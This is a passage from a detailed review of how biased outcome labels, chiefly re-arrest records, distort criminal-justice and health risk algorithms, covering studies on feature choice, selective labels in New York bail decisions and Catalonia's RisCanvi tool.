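Two of the study's results fit this explanation. The simulation first added 3.8 to 8 points to the gap, and doubling the arrest rates for Black people then added only 0.5 to 1.5 more. If unequal arrest rates had caused most of the first increase, that doubling should have had a bigger effect. The gap also did not grow for Hispanic people, whose repeat arrests are closer to those of white people. A run with identical arrest rates for Black and white people would show how much of the widening comes from the random draw, but Zilka and colleagues do not report one.

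The 2022 version gives another reason for caution. In some of its runs, Zilka and colleagues let arrests influence the draw much more strongly. Black people with low scores then had fewer estimated crimes than white people with the same scores, but the result for high scores was mixed and depended heavily on ω. The later tests cover a narrower range than they seem to, because the newer rule weakens the influence of arrests when unseen offences are common. With ten unseen offences per person, setting ω to 10 in the newer rule has the same effect as setting it to 1 in the older one.

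The direction of the finding is still plausible for drug offences, where police records and surveys both show that Black people face more enforcement per day of use. The size of the effect is much less certain. The study's margins of error come from repeating the analysis five times with different random draws, so they do not include uncertainty about the arrest rates or the allocation rule.

The simulation also cannot correct an individual's score. It may assign a man whose only arrest was for theft nine drug offences in one run and six in another, and neither number is evidence of what he did. Zilka and colleagues say that estimating an individual's offending is essentially impossible, and they use the simulated records only to compare groups.

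They recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences that police enforce unevenly, such as drug possession, and checking tools against local arrest patterns. The case for discounting possession arrests is fairly good even without the simulation, because it rests on evidence about drug enforcement. Assault and robbery are harder cases, because the same reasoning would mean giving those arrests more weight for Black people than for white people.

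## Felony records from a large US county: when more data makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature (an input such as age or prior arrests) can make a model better at predicting re-arrest but worse at predicting reoffending. Standard advice in machine learning is to give a model every available feature, because it will learn to ignore the useless ones, but this can fail when the model is trained on a stand-in for the real outcome. A developer following that advice might, for example, add each person's neighbourhood to try to correct for local policing, which arrest records may partly reflect.

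### Two people with the same record

Suppose that in each of two areas, half the offenders commit ten offences a year and half commit two, and each person's rate stays the same from year to year. An offence has a 20% chance of leading to arrest in the heavily policed area and a 10% chance in the other. The table covers people who had exactly one arrest in the first year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
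|---|---|---|
| Share who commit ten offences a year | 46% | 68% |
| Average offences in the second year | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Chance of an arrest in the second year | 60% | 50% |

People in the heavily policed area are arrested after fewer offences on average, so fewer of those with one arrest are frequent offenders. But police are still more likely to arrest them again. A model trained on re-arrest with area as an input will score them at 60% and people elsewhere with one arrest at 50%, even though those elsewhere are more likely to reoffend. Without area, the model will score everyone at about 55%, which is also inaccurate but doesn't rank the lower-risk people higher.

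### Conduct, policing and arrest at two times

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues express this idea in a simple model with five quantities. *Z* is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the person's past and future criminal behaviour, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are past and future arrests. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are related as follows:

- *B*₀ = β*Z* + chance, and *B*₁ = β*Z* + chance
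- *A*₀ = α*Z* + γ*B*₀ + chance, and *A*₁ = α*Z* + γ*B*₁ + chance

Here α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. δ is how much a person's behaviour persists over time for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood.

The researchers trained a small model to predict future arrests from past arrests alone, and a large one that also used the neighbourhood. They set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. The table shows the typical errors (root mean squared errors) their equations give for two values of β. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.

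| Link between neighbourhood and behaviour | Re-arrest, small model | Re-arrest, large model | Reoffending, small model | Reoffending, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Strong (β = 0.5) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The large model always predicts re-arrest better than the small model. But when neighbourhood has no link with behaviour, the large model predicts reoffending worse than the small one, and even worse than predicting the average for everyone.

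In that case, the neighbourhood is misleading rather than merely useless for predicting behaviour, because the model also uses past arrests, which depend on both policing and behaviour. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Among people with the same number of arrests, those from more heavily policed areas must on average have offended less, or they would have more arrests. Because behaviour persists, they will also offend less on average in future.

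In a supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this link, measured as a covariance, equals −αγδ when β is 0, so it disappears if policing doesn't affect arrests, if behaviour doesn't affect them, or if behaviour doesn't persist. They also prove that the link between neighbourhood and future arrests is never negative for people with equal records, whatever the four numbers are.

### When to leave a feature out

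The general result does not depend on this particular model. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the stand-in, *X* the features already in use and *Z* the new one. Let *Ŷ* be the large model's prediction of *Y*′, made from both *X* and *Z*. The large model's mean squared error on the true outcome, minus the small model's, is

(E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)]) − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)].

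The part in brackets is the amount by which *Z* improves the prediction of re-arrest. It can't be negative, and it adds to the large model's error on the true outcome because that model gives more varied scores to people who look the same on *X*. The last term reduces that error if those differences in scores follow differences in reoffending. If they don't, or if they run the other way, the small model is better.

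This leads to a simpler rule for a single feature. The model should omit the feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with re-arrest and reoffending have opposite signs or it has no correlation with reoffending.

The simpler rule requires the large model's prediction to be linear in the new feature. It must have the form *f*(*X*) + *cZ*, with the same *c* for everyone, so a yes-or-no marker adds the same number of percentage points to each person's predicted risk. Logistic regression, a common choice for risk tools, meets this condition only roughly, because it adds a constant to the log-odds rather than to the predicted risk. If the marker raises the predicted risk for some people and lowers it for others, an average correlation can be misleading, and the developer needs the full theorem.

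Opposite signs are enough to justify leaving a feature out, but they aren't necessary. For the linear form, the theorem implies that if the feature's covariance with re-arrest is positive, the small model is better whenever the feature's covariance with reoffending is less than half that value. In the model above, the signs are opposite only when β is below about 0.09, but the small model predicts reoffending better until β reaches about 0.38. Leaving out the neighbourhood can therefore make sense even if people from heavily policed areas offend somewhat more than others with the same record.

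The rule doesn't require removing every feature that policing affects. Prior arrests are a distorted measure of past conduct, but they usually belong in the model because people with more of them are generally more likely both to reoffend and to be arrested again. When the outcome is re-arrest, the rule also applies to features other than place, such as group membership, which Corbett-Davies and Goel propose including. Pennsylvania's decision to leave out county may have made its tool more accurate.

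### The felony cases

For a more realistic test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people from 2013 to 2019 in a large, unnamed US county. The small model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of prior arrests. The large model added a marker for arrests in a "high policing" area, defined as a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

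The re-arrests used for training were real, but the researchers had to simulate reoffending in order to test the models. They gave each person a probability of reoffending of

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + prior arrests/2 + ρ*Z*),

where *Z* is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and logit⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. They chose the other numbers to resemble a regression of actual re-arrests on age and prior arrests. The unknown is ρ, the difference in reoffending between areas for people of the same age and record, which they varied from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two prior arrests in a high-policing area, the chance of reoffending is 21% if ρ is −1, 43% if it is 0 and 67% if it is 1.

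The small model had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending when ρ was negative, and the large model did better only when ρ was sufficiently positive. This result illustrates the theorem but cannot show which model is better for the county, because the researchers chose ρ themselves. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), a news article about the study, overstates the result by presenting this case as evidence that arrests can be a poor predictor of risk to public safety.

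The deciding correlation, between the marker and reoffending, is unobserved, and a developer can calculate only how the marker relates to re-arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped. Both are good evidence that place affects the chance of being caught. But the sign of ρ also depends on how much crime differs between places, which these studies don't establish.

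The marker makes the sign of ρ harder to guess, because a district can have many arrests when police catch a large share of offenders or when there is a lot of crime. In the first case, ρ is likely to be negative. In the second, the chance of arrest per offence may be average or even low, as it is for assault in Memphis, and ρ could be positive. The sign may therefore differ between drug offences and violent ones, although both can count as felonies.

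Cofone and Khern-am-nuai repeat the neighbourhood argument in their criticism of COMPAS. The argument is a sound reason to distrust re-arrest as an outcome, but it doesn't establish that any particular feature makes COMPAS worse at predicting crime without an assumption about the unobserved correlation.

### Health care, where researchers had a better outcome

In health care, researchers were able to check predictions against a more direct measure of the true outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicts a patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient will be. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

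The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit based on cost would have found the algorithm fair. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients had less access to care or less trust in doctors.

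The researchers then trained new models to predict different outcomes. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14% were Black when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. With the manufacturer, they also tested an outcome that combined health and cost, which reduced the racial gap in illness at a given score by 84%.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a public version of the data, which Obermeyer's team had generated artificially to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the outcome and changed the features. The large model used 150 predictors, including race, sex, age and past spending, while the small one used only the 128 that described current health. They then compared how well the models found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

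The small model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is like neighbourhood in the arrest example. Among equally ill patients, it helps predict future spending, but partly because it reflects access to care. However, removing 22 predictors at once doesn't show which of them made the larger model do worse, and a count of diagnosed diseases also depends on seeing a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this second problem against laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

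Training the model on a different outcome is the more direct of the two remedies because it removes the source of the error. Leaving out features is for cases like crime, where nobody has a comparable measure.

### Choosing features without seeing the outcome

The theorem doesn't specify which features to remove when the true outcome is missing. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest asking experts which features should matter and using only those. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then created a biased version by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points.

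One model used about 1,000 numbers that a language model had extracted from the application texts. When the bias was largest, it put almost no women in the top fifth of applicants. A second model used 396 measures that admissions staff considered important, such as grades and work experience. A third model, which used both sets of features, predicted the biased scores better than the second, but the second predicted the original scores best of the three.

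The text features did so much harm because they identified an applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, the AUC was still 0.81. The experts' measures had an AUC of 0.62. Leaving race out of a risk tool may likewise achieve little if the other features reveal it.

The method doesn't carry over easily to criminal justice. When Isley and colleagues gave an unfair advantage to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the expert-based model selected weaker students as the advantage grew, because the experts' list of features included the applicant's subject. Any expert's list for predicting crime would include prior arrests, the feature that uneven policing distorts most directly.

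### More risk markers and more labels

Longer records of the same kind can also widen the relative gap between groups. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) considers a tool that counts risk markers, such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, and flags anyone who has more than a certain share of them. Suppose the tool flags people with at least half of the markers. Among people who won't reoffend, each marker has a 20% chance of appearing in one group and a 30% chance in a second, which police watch more closely. With four independent markers, the tool wrongly flags 18% of these people in the first group and 35% in the second. With ten, it wrongly flags 3% and 15%.

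Both groups benefit from the longer list, but the second group's disadvantage grows from about twofold to more than fourfold. Pollanen proves that the ratio keeps growing exponentially as the tool adds markers. The proof assumes that people who reoffend have the same markers in both groups. This assumption is doubtful because close policing would lengthen their records too. Pollanen accepts that these longer records could offset some of the disadvantage.

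A developer can also collect outcomes for more people. Machine learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which cases to label, and some versions choose cases to reduce unfairness between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested how five ways of choosing cases perform when the labels are biased.

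Their first dataset came from the 1994 US census and recorded whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. Li and colleagues supposed that a user wanted to predict something else, such as whether people's skills deserved that income. To simulate this true outcome, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until the rate for women matched the rate for men. The algorithms had access only to the recorded labels. They started with the labels of five women and five men and collected one more at a time, up to a limit of 200.

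One method, fair active learning, chose people who would both improve the model and reduce the accuracy gap between women and men. The model was at first more accurate for women when judged by recorded income, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But when judged by the simulated true outcome, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. Because the method relied on the biased labels to identify the disadvantaged group, it picked the wrong one.

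The second dataset had 1,471 tweets, some in African American English, that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, Li and colleagues used the label from the worker with the largest bias against that dialect, and treated labels from an earlier, more careful project as the truth. Again, collecting more labels seemed to close the accuracy gap between dialects but actually widened it. In both datasets, the method that looked fairest on the biased labels could be the least fair on the better ones.

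These tests are deliberately severe. The true outcome in the first dataset assumes that women and men deserve high incomes equally often, and the second uses the most biased worker available for each tweet. Neither dataset involves arrests, but fair active learning's developers had tested it on the COMPAS data. If hidden reoffenders made a tool look harsh on one group, as they did for group B in the first worked example, an algorithm that then collected more re-arrest records from that group would reproduce the difference in policing more precisely.

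### Data that would help

A small sample with true outcomes would be more useful than many more re-arrest records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that even a sample too small to train a model could show which features to leave out. In their model of policing and behaviour, if neighbourhood and behaviour are not linked, a study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of showing that neighbourhood's correlation with reoffending is negative. It would need only about 130 to show that neighbourhood's covariance with reoffending is less than half its covariance with re-arrest, which is enough to decide to leave neighbourhood out. A self-report survey the size of Pathways to Desistance could supply such a sample, if people from heavily and lightly policed areas answer equally honestly.

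An auditor could use the same sample to correct error rates. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one, and in its simulations this gave more precise estimates of the gap between groups than the labelled sample alone. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with labels assigned by a language model, recommends checking a sample by hand, measuring the labels' bias in that sample and subtracting it from the full results. Missed cases are the hardest errors to find because they are scattered among many true negatives. In a re-arrest file, the missed cases are people who reoffended but were not re-arrested. The paper therefore advises checking more cases where misses are likely, instead of sampling at random.

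According to *proxymate* (2026), a validation sample can correct a stand-in that is systematically too high or too low, but no later adjustment can fix one that ranks people badly. In that case, researchers need a better stand-in or a new model.

Extra features are also safe if the errors in the outcome are unrelated to them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the stand-in equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the features, adding a feature never makes the predictions worse on average. Re-arrest cannot fully meet this condition, because police can miss only people who reoffend, and the features help predict who reoffends. But the same conclusion holds if every reoffender has an equal chance of arrest. The scores will then be too low by the same proportion for everyone, and more features will still improve them. For a model with many features, an outcome that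 misses a large share of offences evenly can therefore be better than one that misses fewer overall but misses more in some places than in others.

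## New York City bail cases: people whose outcomes are never seen

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Defendants in jail cannot skip a court date or be re-arrested for a crime on the street, so no one can observe what they would have done if released. Developers therefore train pretrial tools, and auditors test them, only on defendants whom judges released, although courts apply the tools to everyone who comes before a judge. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It adds to any distortion from unequal chances of arrest among released defendants.

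### When judges detain one group more readily

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. In each group, 300 people would commit pretrial misconduct if released, meaning they would miss a court date or be arrested again before their case ends. A tool flags 210 of these 300 and 210 of the other 700 in each group. Judges release everyone the tool doesn't flag, plus a randomly chosen 80% of the flagged people in A and 40% of those in B.

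| Measure | Everyone, A and B | Released people, A | Released people, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% (210 of 700) | 25.5% (168 of 658) | 14.6% (84 of 574) |
| False negative rate | 30% (90 of 300) | 34.9% (90 of 258) | 51.7% (90 of 174) |
| Flagged people with misconduct | 50% (210 of 420) | 50% (168 of 336) | 50% (84 of 168) |

The tool works equally well in both groups, but an auditor who has data only on the released people will think it is lenient towards B. The auditor's count leaves out 126 flagged people in B whom judges jailed but who would have done nothing wrong if released. The tool looks even more lenient towards B when judges jail more of the flagged people in that group.

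The measured predictive value is correct only because the judges in the example choose at random which flagged people to release. If they could also identify the riskiest of them in court, the flagged people they released would be safer than flagged people in general, and the measured value would be too low.

To equalize false positive rates on these records, a developer would have to flag more people in group B. Flagging 13% of B's unflagged people at random would raise its measured rate to 25.5%, the same as A's. But the rate across all of group B would rise from 30% to 39%, while A's stayed at 30%. The adjustment would make the tool unfair to the group that judges already treated more harshly.

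Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that this can happen to any tool adjusted in the standard way, by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Under their simplest condition, among people who would behave well if released, those whom judges release in B must have safer scores than all such people in B, while those released in A must have riskier scores than all such people in A. Kallus and Zhou concede that this may be too strong to hold in practice, since sensible judges release safer people from every group. It is enough for the distortion to be larger in B than in A across the range of cut-offs in use. The example meets this weaker condition, because the false positive rate among released people is 15 points too low in B and 4.5 points too low in A. Harshness alone would not cause this distortion, because if judges detained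 half of B by tossing a coin, the released half would still be representative.

Kallus and Zhou list bail among the settings where this problem arises, but their test on real criminal justice data used police stops in New York City. They trained a model on the stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the stops to match the people living in each police precinct, the estimated rate was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. The reweighting assumes that residents police never stopped resemble people of the same race they did stop in that precinct, including in the officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

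Researchers could also reweight bail data by giving more weight to released people whose files resemble those of detained people. But this works only if judges base their decisions on what is in the file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against filling in the missing outcomes this way, because judges also respond to things nobody records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo.

### Using lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes

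Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoid that assumption by comparing judges. New York City assigns bail judges to court shifts by a rotating calendar, and most defendants see a judge soon after their arrest, so neither the police nor the lawyers can easily choose who hears a case. Among cases in the same courtroom, on the same kind of shift and in the same month, the choice of judge is close to random. But the most lenient fifth of the city's judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth, according to *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021).

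If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. No judge does this, but the trend in misconduct rates from stricter to more lenient judges gives an estimate of that rate. Suppose three judges each see 100 similar defendants.

| Share released | Misconduct among released people | People with misconduct, per 100 defendants |
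|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 9 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 |
| 90% | 22.5% | 20.25 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 25% | 25 |

The misconduct rate rises by 2.5 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so a straight line through the three judges' results reaches 25% when everyone is released. By this estimate, 16 of the 40 people detained by the strictest judge would have committed misconduct if released. That is 40%, compared with 15% of the people this judge did release.

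The estimate depends on how far the researchers have to extend the line. Even without a line, the most lenient judge's cases limit the answer to between 20.25% and 30.25%, since the 10 people that judge detained could all have behaved well or all behaved badly if released. Some judges in New York release 85% of defendants or more. At 85%, the range is 15 points, which is wider than the racial gap the researchers wanted to measure, so they need the extrapolation.

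To audit an algorithm, they extrapolate a second quantity for each race: the share of people who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. If *μ* is the misconduct rate at full release, *ρ* this second share, and *T* the share of the group whom the algorithm would release, then

- false negative rate = *ρ*/*μ*
- false positive rate = 1 − (*T* − *ρ*)/(1 − *μ*).

Only *μ* and *ρ* must be extrapolated, because the algorithm can score everyone, including people in jail. The method also doesn't need to assume, as many studies of judges do, that lenient judges release everyone whom stricter judges would release.

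### What they found

The data cover 595,186 cases, heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The detained include people who could not pay the bail a judge had set, and the white group includes white Hispanic people. The gap in release rates was 6.8 percentage points after adjusting for court and time. Arnold and colleagues estimate that at least 4.2 points of that gap arose because judges treated Black and white people with the same potential for misconduct differently. So New York's judges detained Black defendants more readily, like the judges in the example, who detained one group more readily.

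Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, then trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants, using their current charges and criminal history but not their race or sex. They set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges released. A flag here is a recommendation to detain. The misconduct rates below are their estimates, and the other figures follow approximately from their published averages.

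| Measure, if everyone were released | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 65% | 49% |
| Flagged people with misconduct | 56% | 70% |

The algorithm would release white defendants at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimate how much of this gap remains between people with the same potential for misconduct by averaging the racial gaps in the two error rates, weighting each by the share of defendants it applies to. The result, which they call algorithmic discrimination, is 7.9 points, about three-quarters of the raw gap and nearly twice the 4.2 points they found for judges. For a simpler model inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, the figure was 6.7 points.

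About four-fifths of the 7.9 points comes from people who would commit misconduct, because the algorithm would release the white people in this group much more often. The gap in false positive rates is small and could be due to chance. These results therefore give little support to ProPublica's central complaint about COMPAS, that it flagged far more Black than white people who then stayed out of trouble, but they do support its other finding, on false negatives. Judged by predictive value, the algorithm even seems to favour Black defendants, since those it flags are more likely to commit misconduct than the white defendants it flags. As in Broward County, when recorded base rates differ, the conclusion about bias depends on the measure used.

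Selection had little effect on the discrimination estimate. Auditing only released people would have lowered it by 1.2 points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. This is reassuring for New York, where judges release nearly three-quarters of defendants, but the difference may be larger in a court that detains half of them. A small error in the combined measure also doesn't rule out larger errors in its parts.

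### The assumptions

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to check. If it holds, lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. Tests of about a dozen characteristics found only small differences, which chance could explain.

The researchers must also assume that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. This could be wrong if, for example, a lenient judge released people on a promise to return while a strict one released similar people on money bail, and having money at stake made the second group more likely to come back. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no such effect of bail amounts, but say the assumption can't be tested.

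The last assumption is that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. In the 2020 working-paper version of *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, a straight line gives an estimate of 8.6 points, a quadratic curve 8.0 and a flexible local fit 7.9. These estimates are close, so the choice of curve probably didn't produce the finding, but all three would be wrong if the few people whom every judge detains were a very different kind of risk.

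### An uncorrected audit of the same city

In 2019 the Center for Court Innovation, a New York non-profit, published a more conventional audit, *Beyond the Algorithm*. Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a research-only tool from nine factors, including age, sex, charge and past convictions. They applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in the city in 2015 and counted any re-arrest within two years. The false negative rates and predictive values in the table are approximate because they come from the study's rounded figures.

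| Measure | Black defendants | Hispanic defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate | 43% | 34% | 26% |
| Share flagged | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 44% | 48% | 59% |
| Flagged people with a re-arrest | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| AUC | 0.719 | 0.735 | 0.724 |

These results look much more like those for COMPAS. The tool ranks people about equally well in each group, but among people who are not re-arrested, it flags Black people more than twice as often as white people.

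The 13-point gap in false positive rates is far larger than the 2- or 3-point gap in the corrected study, but missing outcomes are probably not the main reason. Part of the difference comes from who counts as white. Adding the Hispanic defendants to the white group would raise that group's false positive rate to about 15% and cut the gap to 8 points. The two studies also used different models, years and outcomes. Picard and colleagues followed people well beyond the end of most cases, so an auditor also has to allow for time in custody, as with the Pathways data.

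Picard and colleagues reject separate cut-offs for each race as impractical and probably unconstitutional. They suggest that courts consider detention only for people who face a violent charge and are also in the higher risk categories. On their data, this might reduce both the number of people in jail and the racial disparity. It would also expose fewer people to the tool's errors, whatever their cause.

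### Correcting the algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later used the same extrapolation to build a fairer algorithm in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They study 567,687 of the city's cases and a simple linear score with 12 inputs. Black defendants scored 2.5 points higher on average than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The journal version (2025) reaches the same conclusions.

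The racial gap in a linear score is the sum of each input's weight multiplied by how much more common that input is among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same misconduct potential. If 30% of Black defendants and 20% of comparable white defendants have a felony conviction, and a conviction adds 10 points to the score, this input adds one point to the gap (0.10 × 10). The remedy is to subtract 0.10 from every Black defendant's conviction marker, adjust the other inputs in the same way, and refit the score.

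The corrected score is built to have no racial gap, and its mean squared error is 12.1% lower than the ordinary score's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits come from separate changes. Fitting the score to estimates for all defendants, instead of only those released, cuts the error by about 12.5% and leaves the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then raises the error slightly. Removing it also requires the court to use each defendant's race, and the researchers acknowledge that the legal status of such a score is unclear.

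### Policing is still in the outcome

Extrapolation estimates how much misconduct would be recorded if everyone were released, which can differ from how much would occur. In the opening example of unequal policing, 40% of each group reoffended, but police re-arrested 30% of one group and 20% of the other. Even if the method recovered both re-arrest rates exactly, the gap between them would come entirely from policing. The estimated 9-point gap in misconduct in New York could likewise come partly or wholly from policing.

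Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that over-policing of Black neighbourhoods could cause some of the difference in misconduct, and that their measure takes such causes as given. If Black and white defendants were actually equally likely to commit misconduct, both groups would contain the same mix of people, and the entire raw gap in recommendations, 10.4 points, would be discrimination by their definition, instead of 7.9 points. If police miss more Black offenders than white ones, as records of robbery and assault suggest, the true gap in conduct is wider than 9 points and the discrimination estimate is probably too high.

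### Missed court dates

An audit can reduce the influence of policing by counting only missed court dates, which the court itself records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi favour outcomes of this kind, and the case for them is especially strong in New York. Unlike most states, New York required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, and the tool the city's judges had used since 2003 predicted that same risk. A missed court date is therefore closer than a re-arrest to what judges there were supposed to assess.

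The racial gap in scores changed with the outcome being predicted. When Arnold and colleagues trained their linear score to predict only re-arrest, Black defendants scored 2.4 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for re-arrest. When they trained it to predict only missed court dates, the corresponding gap was 1.1 points. The gap may be smaller because policing has less influence on missed court dates, or because the scores are less spread out. If missed dates are rarer or harder to predict, everyone's scores will be closer together, and so will the two groups' averages.

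Using missed court dates as the outcome doesn't entirely remove the influence of policing from the data. Everyone in a bail file is there because of an arrest, and the inputs still include past convictions and re-arrests. People whom police arrest more often also have more court dates to miss. Within a single case, a defendant with ten hearings has more chances to miss one than a defendant with two, so a group whose cases take more hearings will look less reliable. The outcome is also still missing for people in jail, so an auditor has to extrapolate whether the outcome is missed dates or re-arrest.

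The main limitation is that failing to appear is a different risk from reoffending. Someone who misses a hearing because of a work shift or a forgotten date may be no danger to anyone, while someone who commits a robbery on bail may attend every hearing. Summaries of research can confuse the two. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an algorithm tested by Kleinberg and colleagues could have reduced the crime rate by up to 24.7%, but "crime" in that study primarily meant failure to appear. In states where judges must also consider public safety, a tool that passes a fairness audit on missed court dates could still be unfair in predicting new crimes.

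## Catalonia's prison tool: counting returns to prison instead of arrests

Missed court dates involve the police less than re-arrests do, but they measure something other than crime. An alternative is to count new crimes only after a court has acted on them. Catalonia, a Spanish region that runs its own prisons, does roughly this with RisCanvi, the risk tool its prisons have used since 2009.

### What RisCanvi predicts

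RisCanvi scores five risks: self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of temporary leave, general recidivism and violent recidivism. A 10-item screening version rates each risk as low or high, and a full 43-item version adds a medium level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that prisons use the ratings in decisions about leave, transfers and parole. A judge considering parole typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions (Euronews, 2024). Staff can override a rating, but prosecutors have reportedly cited high scores in parole hearings even after staff had lowered them.

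Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, say that recidivism in RisCanvi's training data means entering prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Dribia Data Research's audit of the tool, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), used a broader measure of general recidivism that also counts community sentences and returns to prison on remand (detention before trial). By that measure, about 30% of the people released in 2015 had reoffended by 2020. About 7% had returned to prison for a violent crime.

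Both definitions exclude people who return to prison for a crime committed before their release. This matters in Spain, where trials can take so long that someone finishes one sentence and then starts another for an older crime. But counting remand weakens the claim that a court has established guilt. The condensed labelling code that Singh and Castillo publish also counts remand. It checks the date of the crime for convictions, but for remand it checks only that the detention began after release. Unless the full code handles remand differently, it could count someone detained over an old accusation as a recidivist.

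For the three risks inside prison, Dribia Data Research counted incidents that staff recorded in the six months after an assessment. These records depend on how closely staff watch each prisoner, much as arrests depend on policing.

### The 2026 study

Singh and Castillo give two reasons for avoiding re-arrest as an outcome. A court examines the evidence before it convicts anyone, and arrest rates often differ between groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce the difference. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of recidivism into an algorithm, which they checked against official labels for people released between 2010 and 2015. They then applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Of these people, 39% recidivated. The rate was 42% for foreigners and 37% for Spaniards, and 50% for people under 30 and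 36% for older people.

They trained new models on the earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models included CatBoost, a machine-learning method that Dribia Data Research had recommended, and a simple points system. The last column of the table combines many points systems and gives each person the lowest score that any of them produces. The share flagged follows from the error rates and the 29% recidivism rate in the test group.

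| Measure | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Points system | Lowest of many scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 8% | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| Correct predictions | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap between groups, false positives | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
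| Largest gap between groups, false negatives | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

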